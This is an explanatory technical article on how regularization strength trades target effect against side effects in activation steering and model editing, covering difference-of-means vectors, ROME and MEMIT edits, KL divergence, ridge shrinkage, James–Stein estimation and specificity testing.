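# Regularization strength in activation steering and model editing: trading target effect against side effects

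## Steering, editing and their side effects

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next in a text. It generates text by picking a token, appending it and repeating the calculation. Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that the calculation depends on. Developers who later want different behaviour usually train the model further or put instructions in the prompt.

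Two other methods work on the model's internals directly. Activation steering adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's intermediate results as it runs. Model editing changes some of the weights by a small amount, found by solving an equation, without further training. Researchers mostly use steering for broad traits, such as how readily a model refuses a request, and editing for single facts. Both methods take little compute, but they tend to disturb abilities that nobody set out to change, and larger interventions generally disturb more. Regularization adds a penalty for size or damage to the calculation, which favors a gentler solution. Choosing how strong to make the penalty requires some idea of what happens inside the model.

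### Activations and the residual stream

The models discussed here are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, and before the first layer this vector encodes only the token itself. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. Within a layer, attention first moves information between token positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, processes each position separately. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an *activation*. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of the models steered in *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), has 32 layers, and each of its activations has 4,096 numbers.

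Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the *residual stream*. At any depth it is the sum of the token's original encoding and everything the layers so far have added:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard function (the softmax) converts the scores into probabilities.

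As Elhage and colleagues point out, anything added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. A vector that an experimenter adds at layer 13 therefore reaches every later layer in the same way as the model's own computations. This allows steering to work but also makes its effects hard to confine.

### How to build a steering vector

A steering vector starts from contrasting examples. Take sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they would like to hear. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, use multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other shows its opposite. They run the model on each question twice, once with the letter of the first answer at the end and once with the letter of the second, and record the activation at that letter. The two texts differ by a single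 token. Subtracting one activation from the other and averaging over all $N$ questions gives the vector:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ is the activation for the answer that shows the behaviour, and $h_i^{-}$ is the activation for the opposite answer. Each question has one answer of each kind, so the result equals the average positive activation minus the average negative one. It is usually called a *difference-of-means* vector.

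An earlier method, Activation Addition, extracted a vector from a single pair of texts, but any two texts differ in many ways besides the trait of interest. Averaging over hundreds of pairs cancels differences that vary randomly from question to question, but not those that vary with the trait. If the sycophantic answer were always labeled A, the vector would represent "A" as much as sycophancy. Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, therefore shuffle the letters before extracting vectors.

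To steer, one adds the vector at the chosen layer while the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The number α is the *steering coefficient*. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour, a negative α pushes it away, and zero leaves it unchanged. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token position after the user's prompt, while Tan and colleagues add it only at the last position. In one example from the Panickssery paper, a user proposes eating nothing but dessert at every meal. With α = 2 the model replies that this is a great idea, and with α = −2 it politely warns about sugar, calories and fat.

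### How to edit a fact

Steering affects a model only while the vector is being added, but an edit stays in the weights, and any later edit is made on top of it.

The best-known editing methods rest on a hypothesis about how MLPs work, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) set out in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Each MLP contains two matrices, and they treat the second, $W$, as a store of associations. The vector that goes into $W$ is the *key* and represents a subject, such as the Space Needle. The vector that comes out is the *value* and carries facts about that subject, such as its being in Seattle. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.) The hypothesis is appealing because it turns changing what the model has stored about the Space Needle into a linear algebra problem.

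Suppose someone wants to move the Space Needle to Paris. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), first finds the key. It runs the model on the name "Space Needle" after a variety of short random openings and averages the vectors that arrive at $W$ on the last token of the name. Next it finds the new value, by searching numerically for an output vector that makes "Paris" the likely completion of a sentence about where the Space Needle is. The last step replaces $W$ with $W + \Delta$, choosing the change $\Delta$ so that

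$$(W+\Delta)\,k_* = v_* \qquad\text{and}\qquad (W+\Delta)\,k \approx W k \ \text{ for other keys } k$$

where $k_*$ is the Space Needle's key and $v_*$ the value for Paris.

The second condition is harder to meet because every subject's key goes through the same matrix, so an edit for the Space Needle can change the outputs for other subjects too. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Delta k$. If $\Delta$ is the smallest change that satisfies the first condition, $\Delta k$ is proportional to the dot product of $k$ and the Space Needle's key $k_*$. The edit therefore leaves the values of keys at right angles to $k_*$ exactly as they were but changes those of similar keys. Better choices of $\Delta$ take into account which other keys are common, as discussed in the section on weight edits.

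### Efficacy and side effects

*Efficacy* is how far an intervention changes the behaviour it targets. *Side effects* are changes in anything else. Suppose steering a model to be less sycophantic reduces the number of false user statements it agrees with from 40 out of 100 to 15, and the number of arithmetic problems it solves from 80 out of 100 to 74. The drop of 25 in false agreement is the efficacy, and the drop of 6 in solved problems is a side effect. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on what the model is for. A model used to tutor mathematics would presumably need a weaker intervention than one used to edit film reviews.

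*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures side effects on language quality, task capabilities, and safety and reliability, and counts a change as damage when the score gets worse. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) defines a side effect more broadly, as any change, in either direction, in a behaviour other than the steered one. Its example is a model that becomes more concise and, as a result, seems less expert. The narrower definition is easier to act on, but it requires knowing which direction is worse, and for a trait like concision there may be no general answer.

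Work on model editing has its own measures of target effect and side effects. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, count an edit as effective when the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Generalization is the same test on paraphrased prompts. They measure side effects by *specificity*, the share of prompts about neighbouring facts on which the model's prediction stays the same. The efficacy test is easy to pass. A model edited to answer "Paris" instead of "Seattle" would pass if it gave Paris a probability of 2% and Seattle 1%, though it would rarely write "Paris".

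Why should sycophancy have anything to do with arithmetic? One common explanation begins with the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. If a model represents more features than that, some of the directions must overlap, an arrangement that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey under the name superposition. Now suppose that a later layer picks up some quantity useful for arithmetic along a direction $u$. After steering, it gets

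$$u\cdot(h+\alpha v) = u\cdot h + \alpha\,(u\cdot v)$$

so the quantity is off by α times the overlap between $u$ and the steering vector. In this simplified picture the movement along $v$ itself is also proportional to α. Halving α halves the error and the intended push alike. To improve the bargain, and not just strike it at a different point, one has to change the direction of $v$. Real layers are not linear, so the proportions will not hold exactly, least of all for large α.

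### Two measures of change in the output

A benchmark, such as a set of arithmetic problems, tests one ability. Two other quantities measure more broadly because they are computed directly from the model's next-token probabilities.

*Cross-entropy* measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and cross-entropy is the average of these losses over many positions. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if it gave it 0.1.

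*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the changed model's probabilities are from the original model's. No correct answer comes into it. Writing $P$ for the original model's probabilities and $Q$ for the changed model's,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{\text{tokens}} P \log\frac{P}{Q}$$

which is zero when the two agree completely and positive otherwise.

If the original model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and an intervention changes these to 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.51 whichever token comes next in the text. The cross-entropy at this position falls from 0.69 to 0.11 if the first token comes next, but rises to 2.30 if the second does. If each came next half the time, as the original model predicted, cross-entropy would rise by 0.51 on average, the same as the KL divergence. KL divergence is therefore the stricter test of whether an intervention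 changed the model's predictions, while cross-entropy is the better test of whether it made them worse.

The order of the distributions in KL divergence matters, since swapping $P$ and $Q$ in the example gives 0.37, and papers use different orders. Meng and colleagues put the changed model first in the KL term they use to preserve the model's other predictions about a subject while searching for the new value. The choice of prompts matters more than the order. A large divergence may be desirable on prompts about the target behaviour, so side effects should be measured with KL divergence on unrelated prompts.

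### The penalty and the direction of the dial

A penalty is an extra term in the quantity that a method minimises. In general form, the method looks for the intervention with the smallest value of

$$\text{shortfall on the target} \;+\; \lambda \times \text{damage}$$

and λ, the *penalty strength*, sets how much a unit of damage counts against a unit of shortfall. At λ = 0 only the target matters. As λ grows, the best solution becomes gentler (statisticians speak of shrinkage), until leaving the model alone is the cheapest option.

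Editing methods fit this form well. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes both ROME and its successor MEMIT, which inserts many facts together, as balancing *preservation* of old associations against *memorization* of new ones. ROME requires the new key to produce the new value exactly, while MEMIT allows some error and uses λ to set how much error to accept in exchange for better preservation.

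Plain steering has no penalty term. The user limits the intervention by hand, through α. Some methods have both dials, with λ shaping the vector during its construction and α scaling it afterwards. They turn in opposite directions:

- **λ up: weaker intervention.**
- **α up: stronger intervention.** For a negative α, "up" means further from zero.

Whether an intervention is useful depends on its strength. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) write that the intended behaviour never appears if the strength is too low, and that the model's performance degrades beyond repair if it is too high. The usable range lies between these extremes and may be narrow.

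The original papers differ in notation. Tan and colleagues write λ for the steering coefficient, so a larger λ means a *stronger* intervention. In *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli, 2024), λ multiplies the preservation term, which matches the convention here. Other papers write the penalty as μ or β. The benchmark *SteeringSafety* (2025) also uses different terms for target effect and side effects.

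| Work | Its term or symbol | Term or symbol here |
|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | multiplier | α |
| Tan and colleagues | λ (multiplier) | α |
| Yang and colleagues | steering factor, α | α |
| Yoon and colleagues | λ, on changes to preserved facts | λ |
| Suresh and Hariharan | λ, on the size of the weight change | λ |
| *SteeringSafety* | effectiveness, entanglement | efficacy, side effects |

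An α of 2 can be a small push in one paper and a large one in another, because papers scale their steering vectors differently. Panickssery and colleagues multiply the raw difference of means by α. Raj first rescales the vectors for different behaviours to a common length within each layer. Ong and colleagues use vectors of length one, together with a factor that evens out the size of the push across layers.

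## How a penalty shrinks an intervention

The effect of λ is easiest to see in ridge regression, a well-understood way of fitting a linear formula to noisy data. Several editing methods use equations of nearly the same form. Extending the analysis to steering, which adds a vector to a model rather than fitting a formula to data, requires assumptions that real networks only partly meet.

### Ridge regression

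Suppose a table $X$ has one row per observation and one column per measured quantity, and a vector $y$ holds the outcomes. Linear regression finds weights $w$ that make $Xw$ close to $y$. Ordinary least squares uses the weights that minimize the total squared error, $\|y-Xw\|^2$.

This works badly when columns nearly repeat each other. If two slightly inaccurate rulers measure the same people, the prediction depends almost entirely on the sum of the two rulers' weights. Weights of 50 and −49 then fit about as well as 0.5 and 0.5, and measurement error decides between them. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, showed that least-squares weights are too long on average, and that the excess is worst in problems like this one. Their remedy was to penalise length:

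$$\min_w \;\|y-Xw\|^2+\lambda\|w\|^2 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad w_\lambda=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

(They write $k$ for λ.) The singular value decomposition, $X=UDV^\top$, lets us read this formula one direction at a time. The columns $v_j$ of $V$ are perpendicular directions in weight space. The total squared variation of the data along $v_j$ is $d_j^2$, and the column $u_j$ of $U$ is the matching pattern across observations. For the two rulers, $d^2$ is large in the direction that raises both weights together and tiny in the direction that raises one and lowers the other.

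Because the directions are at right angles, the problem splits into separate problems with one unknown each. Writing $c_j$ for the amount of $v_j$ in the solution, one minimises $(u_j\cdot y-d_jc_j)^2+\lambda c_j^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$c_j=\frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2+\lambda}\times\frac{u_j\cdot y}{d_j}$$

The second fraction is the ordinary least-squares answer. The first is the *shrinkage factor*, the share of that answer that survives the penalty. It equals one half when $d_j^2=\lambda$, approaches 1 where the data vary much more than that, and approaches 0 where they vary much less. Here are the factors for three directions:

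| λ | $d^2=100$ | $d^2=10$ | $d^2=1$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

Statisticians call the sum the *effective degrees of freedom*. At λ = 10, the formula still has three weights but fits the data about as flexibly as an unpenalised formula with 1.5 weights.

The effect of λ depends on its size relative to the $d_j^2$. Doubling the amount of data roughly doubles every $d_j^2$ and so halves the effect of the same λ. In *CAST*, Heyden, Ullah and colleagues (2026) use ridge regression to write new classes into the weights of an image classifier, and they interpret λ as the amount of evidence needed to trust a direction.

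### Bias and variance

Suppose now that the outcomes really do follow a linear formula, plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If the true amount of direction $v_j$ is $a_j$, the expected squared error along that direction is

$$\underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2 d_j^2}{(d_j^2+\lambda)^2}}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\frac{\lambda^2a_j^2}{(d_j^2+\lambda)^2}}_{\text{squared bias}}$$

Raising λ reduces variance, the error that would change with a fresh sample, but increases bias, the systematic error from pulling the answer towards zero.

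With $\sigma^2=1$ and $a_j=1$, the error in a weak direction with $d^2=1$ is 1.00 without a penalty, and λ = 1 halves it. In a strong direction with $d^2=100$, λ = 1 only reduces the error from 0.0100 to 0.0099. Raising λ from 1 to 10 increases the error in both directions, to 0.0165 in the strong direction, which is higher than without a penalty.

Hoerl and Kennard proved that some positive λ always gives a lower total error than λ = 0, because near zero the variance falls while the squared bias barely rises. Any positive λ up to $\sigma^2$ divided by the largest $a_j^2$ lowers the error. But the user doesn't know the $a_j$, and Hoerl and Kennard concluded that no clear-cut automatic rule for choosing the penalty was possible.

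### Soft shrinkage and hard cutoffs

One could instead keep the strongest directions unchanged and drop the rest, giving them shrinkage factors of 1 and 0 respectively. With a cutoff at $d^2=5$, the three directions in the table would get factors of 1, 1 and 0.

A hard cutoff is simple to describe and removes weak directions completely. But it can keep a direction with $d^2$ of 5.1 and drop one with 4.9, and a slightly different sample could reverse the two. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, which introduced a method between the two approaches, makes the same comparison between dropping whole variables and ridge regression: ridge regression is more stable because it shrinks coefficients continuously, but it sets none of them to exactly zero. In high dimensions, the small factors that remain can add up. Four thousand directions with a factor of 0.01 each still add 40 effective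 degrees of freedom, which may be more than all the strong directions add together.

Language models offer a direct test case in the *conceptor*, a matrix that multiplies activations, where ordinary steering adds a vector to them. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, fit one by what amounts to ridge regression of activations on themselves:

$$\min_C\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\|x_i-Cx_i\|^2+\lambda\|C\|^2$$

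Here the $x_i$ are activations on sentences about a concept such as sentiment. The solution has shrinkage factors $r_j/(r_j+\lambda)$, where $r_j$ is the average squared activation along direction $j$. Papers on conceptors usually set an "aperture" instead of $\lambda$, which equals one over the aperture squared. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) describes a version that combines soft and hard shrinkage by keeping only the leading directions and shrinking those.

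Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues add up the shrinkage factors and treat the sum as the number of directions the conceptor occupies. This sum measures the intervention's effective degrees of freedom, and with 200 sentences it can't exceed 200. Sentiment took up the fewest directions, political leaning more, and depression the most.

They then divided the sum by the number of dimensions and tested whether the result indicates the layers where a concept is easiest to read. They measured readability by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, at every layer. They compared this soft measure with a hard-cutoff statistic, the share of variance in the top ten directions. On Qwen-2.5-3B, the soft measure correlated with probe performance at 0.84 or more on five of six test sets, while the hard one never exceeded 0.30. On Gemma-2-2B, the two did about equally well.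 They attribute the gap on Qwen to its activations collapsing into very few directions, which leaves little for a top-ten statistic to detect. These results don't show whether steering works at the layers where a concept is readable.

In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) fitted 21 conceptors, for seven traits in three models, and compared a summary of the shrinkage factors (the sum of their squares divided by their sum) with how far steering changed the trait. The correlation was 0.10, indistinguishable from zero.

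Razdan and Balamurugan's experiments also show the effect of copying λ from another setting. They took λ = 400 from work on an older model, GPT-J. In the conceptor with the strongest direction, the largest shrinkage factor at that λ was 0.17. It would have been 0.45 at λ = 100 and 0.99 at λ = 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, no factor exceeded 0.002. The intervention was meant to filter out a trait by subtracting the conceptor's output and then doubling what remained, but with factors this small it mostly just doubled its input. When they removed the conceptor and kept everything else, the average trait score did not change detectably in any of twelve settings, although the wording changed in 285 of 480 responses.

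Soft shrinkage also doesn't delete information, because it can be reversed. If a filter multiplies a direction by 0.1, multiplying by 10 restores it. Razdan and Balamurugan found that newly trained probes predicted the traits equally well before and after soft filtering, with a balanced accuracy of 0.893 both times. LEACE, a method that removes one direction completely, lowered this to 0.663. The difference probably overstates LEACE's advantage, since the soft filter had almost no effect at λ = 400, but soft filtering is reversible at any positive λ.

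### From regression to interventions

The ridge regression results are standard statistics. Applying the same algebra to steering requires a model of what a steering vector does, and the simplest one makes two assumptions about small interventions.

Let $u=\alpha v$ be the vector added to the activations. We assume that the target behaviour changes in proportion to $u$, so the gain is $g\cdot u$, where $g$ gives the rate at which the behaviour responds to movement in each direction. We also assume that damage grows with the square of $u$, as $\tfrac12u^\top Au$, where the damage matrix $A$ determines how harmful each direction is. A later section covers how to choose $A$.

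Damage, measured by KL divergence from the original model, is quadratic for small $u$, even though the gain is linear. KL divergence is zero at $u=0$ and can never be negative, so its slope there must be zero and its leading term is a quadratic form. This agrees with the earlier example in which steering shifted a quantity used for arithmetic in proportion to α, because KL divergence roughly adds up the squares of such shifts. The slope of a benchmark score at $u=0$ can instead be positive or negative, so a small push might even improve the score.

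Now choose $u$ to maximise gain minus penalised damage:

$$\max_u\; g\cdot u-\frac{\lambda}{2}u^\top Au$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $g=\lambda Au$, and therefore

$$u=\frac{1}{\lambda}A^{-1}g$$

Writing $G$ for the number $g^\top A^{-1}g$,

$$\text{gain}=\frac{G}{\lambda},\qquad \text{damage}=\frac{G}{2\lambda^2}=\frac{\text{gain}^2}{2G}$$

Halving λ doubles the gain and quadruples the damage. If a steering vector reduces sycophantic answers by 10 percentage points at a KL divergence of 0.02, this model predicts a divergence of 0.08 for a reduction of 20 points. Each additional point of reduction adds more damage than the one before, so giving up a little efficacy can remove a good deal of damage. At the chosen point, λ is the amount of gain added per unit of additional damage, for small changes.

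The level of the whole curve depends on $G$, and λ has no influence on that. Any other direction $v$ also has linear gain and quadratic damage, only on a curve at least as bad:

$$\text{damage}=\frac{v^\top Av}{2\,(g\cdot v)^2}\times\text{gain}^2$$

With a linear gain, unlike in ridge regression, there is no unpenalised solution to shrink, because $u$ grows without limit as λ approaches zero. Changing λ changes the length of $u$ but not its direction. An edit that inserts a fact is different, because once the model gives the new answer, a larger edit gains nothing. Adding a term $-\tfrac12u^\top Hu$ for this saturation changes the solution to $(H+\lambda A)^{-1}g$. Each direction then has a shrinkage factor of $h/(h+\lambda a)$, where $h$ and $a$ are the strengths of $H$ and $A$ in that direction, so changing λ now changes the direction of $u$ too. Weight edits belong to this second case,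 and a later section counts the degrees of freedom that a batch of them uses.

### Penalty, coefficient and budget

In the linear-gain model, λ, α and a budget are three ways of setting the same dial. Fix the direction $v=A^{-1}g$, and the solution is simply $\alpha v$ with $\alpha=1/\lambda$. Alternatively, ask for the largest gain whose damage stays within ε. The answer is again a multiple of $v$, with

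$$\alpha=\frac1\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{G}}$$

so quadrupling the budget permits only twice the coefficient. Hoerl and Kennard gave the corresponding result for ridge regression, in which penalising the length of the weights and fixing it in advance trace out the same set of solutions.

Raj looks for the largest gain in the target behaviour that keeps the loss on protected benchmarks within a limit, ε. This is probably the easiest form for most users to think about, because a team can debate a limit like "at most two points of accuracy" but not a setting like "λ = 400".

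The equivalence can fail in a real network, where gain need not be linear. Suppose the behaviour hardly appears below some threshold, so that a weak intervention gains 1 point at a damage of 1, and a stronger one gains 4 points at a damage of 2. A user with a damage budget of 1 would choose the weak intervention, but no value of λ selects it. Below λ = 2 the strong intervention has the best score, and above λ = 2 not intervening is best. Someone who sweeps λ would see the solution jump from no intervention to the strong one and might conclude that there are no options in between.

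When a method searches numerically for a vector, two nearby values of λ may lead to quite different vectors. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (Wang and Ji, 2025) explains that objectives involving neural networks are typically non-convex and have no closed-form solution, and that iterative search does not always find the best solution.

The quadratic model also implies that steering by α and by −α does equal damage. *Why Steering Works* (2026) drops that assumption. It treats normal activations as lying on or near a curved surface. In its model, capability is highest where the line of steering meets the surface and decays as steering moves away, at rates that may differ by direction. The budget form is least affected by these complications because it only requires comparing interventions that someone has already tried.

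### Noise and entanglement

So far $v$ has been a known vector, but in practice the user has an estimate from a finite number of example pairs:

$$\hat v=v+e$$

Steering with $\hat v$ pushes the model along both $v$ and the error $e$. The push along $e$ does damage and, on average, has no benefit. This error is statistical variance, and using more example pairs reduces it.

The true vector can also cause side effects, because of the overlap between features described earlier. More data won't remove this *entanglement*, because the estimate converges on the true vector, which is itself entangled.

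In *Molecules Meet Language*, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) found an unusually clear example of entanglement without noise, though in a generative model of molecules rather than a language model. They looked for directions that change chemical properties, then repeated the fit on 100 resampled datasets. The directions hardly changed for nearly all properties, but they aligned with superficial features of the text that encodes a molecule, such as the text's length, far more than random directions would. When Elabid and colleagues removed the part of each property that those features predict, the alignment fell but stayed above the random level.

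Something similar may happen in language models. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane and tests the model on a set of benchmarks at every 10° around the full circle. Accuracy mostly held up and sometimes improved, but it dropped on all the benchmarks in one range of angles. The paper attributes the drop to a competing feature in the same plane and considers smaller models more prone to it. It does not isolate that feature, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

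λ governs both the trade-off between efficacy and side effects and the trade-off between bias and variance, but the two are different. In estimation, the best λ brings the estimate closest to the truth, and the shrinkage it requires fades as data accumulate. In steering, the best λ depends on how much damage the user will accept, and when the target effect and side effects are entangled, some shrinkage is worthwhile even with unlimited data. Choosing λ by how well a fitted model predicts held-out data therefore solves only the estimation problem.

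### A noisy steering vector in numbers

We can estimate how much of a typical steering vector is noise using an example layer with 4,096 dimensions and a true vector of squared length 25. We assume that the activation difference for a single pair varies around the true vector independently in each coordinate, with variance 1.

Averaging 200 pairs reduces the variance per coordinate to 1/200. Over 4,096 coordinates, the noise then has an expected squared length of 4,096/200 = 20.5. The estimated vector has a squared length of about 45.5, with 25 from the true vector and 20.5 from noise. In so many dimensions the noise is almost at right angles to the true vector, so the cosine between the estimated and true vectors is about $\sqrt{25/45.5}=0.74$, an angle of 42°.

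Multiplying the estimate by a single number $c$ gives an expected squared error of $20.5c^2+25(1-c)^2$. The error is smallest at $c=25/45.5=0.55$, where it is 11.3, compared with 20.5 at $c=1$.

| Pairs | Squared length of noise | Best $c$ | Cosine with true vector | Damage at equal gain (true vector = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20.5 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 1.82 |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.08 |

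The last column is based on the assumptions that steps of equal size do equal damage in every direction and that the behaviour responds only to movement along the true vector. Under those assumptions, a vector from 200 pairs does 82% more damage than the true one for the same effect. Using 2,000 pairs removes nearly all of the excess damage.

Computing $c$ seems to require the true length, which nobody knows. A famous result in statistics gets around this. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) recounts the history. In 1956 Charles Stein proved that, for three or more unknown means, the obvious estimate (the observation itself) is never the best available. A shrunken estimate, which James and Stein published in 1961, has a smaller expected squared error whatever the true means are. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) applies the same principle to a sample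 mean, which is what a difference-of-means vector is. For $p$ dimensions, $n$ pairs and noise variance $\sigma^2$ per coordinate, the multiplier is

$$c=1-\frac{(p-2)\,\sigma^2/n}{\|\hat v\|^2}$$

For an estimate of typical length from 200 pairs this again gives 0.55, without any knowledge of the true vector.

The assumption of equal, independent noise is optimistic. *Adaptive Experimental Design Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) discusses Bock's version for correlated noise, which is guaranteed to improve on the raw estimate if the total noise variance is more than twice the variance in the noisiest direction. The guarantee no longer holds if one direction has most of the noise. Some models' activations do concentrate in a few directions, so this condition is worth checking before relying on the formula.

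Real steering vectors also seem to be less noisy than the example. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) extracted vectors for 36 behaviours from Llama 2-7B-Chat, which has 4,096 dimensions, and compared vectors from small samples with a reference vector from 500 pairs. Most exceeded a cosine of 0.9 with the reference at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. These figures somewhat overstate how close the vectors are to the true ones, because the small samples were drawn from the same 500 pairs and share their noise. In the worked example, this overlap would raise the cosine at 100 pairs from 0.62 to 0.71, which is still well below 0.9. A behaviour that just reached 0.9 at 100 pairs would have about a fifth of the example's noise relative to its signal, and 200 pairs would bring its vector to a cosine of roughly 0.93 with the true one. For such behaviours, entanglement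 is likely to be the larger problem.

### Why rescaling does not help

Multiplying the vector by 0.55 cut its squared error almost in half, but this has no benefit if α is tuned afterwards. The intervention is $\alpha c\hat v$, so a user who finds that α = 2 works best with the raw vector will find that α = 3.6 works best with the shrunken one, and both produce the same model. Shrinking changes neither the cosine with the true vector, which is still 0.74, nor the trade-off frontier.

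Scalar shrinkage can help when nobody tunes α, for instance when a team applies many vectors with the same α and some come from far fewer examples than others. When α is tuned, shrinkage can improve the result only if it shrinks some directions more than others.

Suppose the whole true vector in the example lay within 100 known directions. Keeping only those would reduce the noise from 20.5 to 0.5 and raise the cosine from 0.74 to 0.99 with no new data. Keeping 100 random directions instead would remove most of the true vector along with the noise, and the cosine would fall to about 0.12. *Augmented James–Stein estimation for leading eigenvectors and eigenspaces in high dimensions* (2026) states that, in the related problem of estimating the main directions of variation in a dataset, shrinking an estimate towards a chosen subspace helps only if the subspace contains more of the signal than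 its dimension alone would predict. A user therefore needs information about where the target lies, or about which directions cause side effects.

### The objection that ridge rotates the vector

Some steering methods take their vector from a probe, such as a linear formula that predicts sentiment from activations. The formula's weights give the steering direction. Elabid and colleagues prefer to fit such probes without a penalty because ridge regression may shrink or rotate that direction.

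A penalty that shrinks weak directions more than strong ones also rotates the intervention vector. This is a problem only if the unpenalised direction was worth preserving, which Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They used 8,000 names to train probes to read a person's year of birth from activations in Llama-2-7B. They then replaced one person's activation along the probe's direction with another's and checked whether the model's prediction of the decade of birth moved accordingly. For comparison, they used a direction trained directly to make such swaps succeed.

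| Direction | Error when reading birth year | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Probe without penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge probe, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The unpenalised probe gave the most accurate readout but was useless for steering, because its error of 13.7 was the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe's readout was less accurate, but it steered nearly as well as the reference. In this case, the penalty helped by rotating the probe's direction.

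The reason follows from the shrinkage formula. Along each principal direction of the activations, the probe's weight is

$$w=\frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance}+\lambda/n}$$

Without a penalty, the denominator is close to zero in directions where activations barely vary, so even a small covariance produces a very large weight. Emneby and colleagues found that the unpenalised probes put their weight on these directions, which the model hardly uses. Sampling noise causes only some of this covariance. When they repeated the test without sampling, on a small transformer for which they could list every possible input, the unpenalised direction was still almost at right angles to the reference (89.8°), compared with 28.9° for the ridge probe.

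Steering improved as the penalty λ increased, then got worse. λ was chosen using swap results on the same data as the reported results, so the ridge figures are somewhat optimistic, though hardly by enough to explain the gap.

The usual steering vector, the difference of class means, is at the heavily penalised end of the ridge family, and the unpenalised probe is at the other end. As λ grows very large, the formula's denominator becomes the same for every direction, so the probe points along the covariance with the target. For a target with two equally common classes, that is the direction of the difference between the class means. Ridge cannot degrade this vector by rotating it further, but a vector between the two ends might steer better.

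Reweighting directions can also make steering worse. Razdan and Balamurugan tried the classical Fisher direction, which multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the activations' within-class covariance. In the notation used here, this is $A^{-1}g$, with the covariance as the damage matrix $A$ and the difference of means in place of $g$. They scored each direction by multiplying the reduction in the trait by the coherence of the text, and the Fisher direction beat the plain difference of means in only 2 of 21 settings. A likely explanation is that inverting a covariance amplifies the same low-variance directions that distorted the unpenalised probes. $A^{-1}g$ is the best direction only if $A$ reflects how much a movement damages the model, and the variance of activations may be a poor measure of that damage.

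## Deciding what must not change and measuring it

Any formula for damage depends on what counts as damage, so the first practical step is to list what the intervention must not change and choose a test for each item. This comes before tuning because a search over strengths can only avoid damage that the tests measure.

Suppose a team wants to make a tutoring model less sycophantic. The list of what must not change should include fluency, knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and safety behaviour (both answering harmless requests and declining harmful ones). People tend to forget behaviours that are close to the target. The tutor should still agree with a student who is right, for example, but a vector built from examples of disagreement could make it contradict students whether or not they are right.

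### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, use *specificity* for the requirement that an intervention change only its target. This is broader than the measure of the same name in model editing, and they divide it into three kinds:

- *General specificity*: the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities.
- *Control specificity*: behaviours closely related to the target stay as they were.
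- *Robust specificity*: those related behaviours also survive a change in the kind of input, including hostile input.

For the tutor, general specificity means that it still solves equations, and control specificity means that it still agrees with students who are correct. Robust specificity means that it still agrees with those students when they are rude or write in Spanish.

Goyal and Daumé tested steering as a way to reduce over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They measured general specificity by perplexity (a fluency measure derived from cross-entropy), MMLU (a multiple-choice knowledge test) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They measured control specificity by checking whether the model still refused harmful requests.

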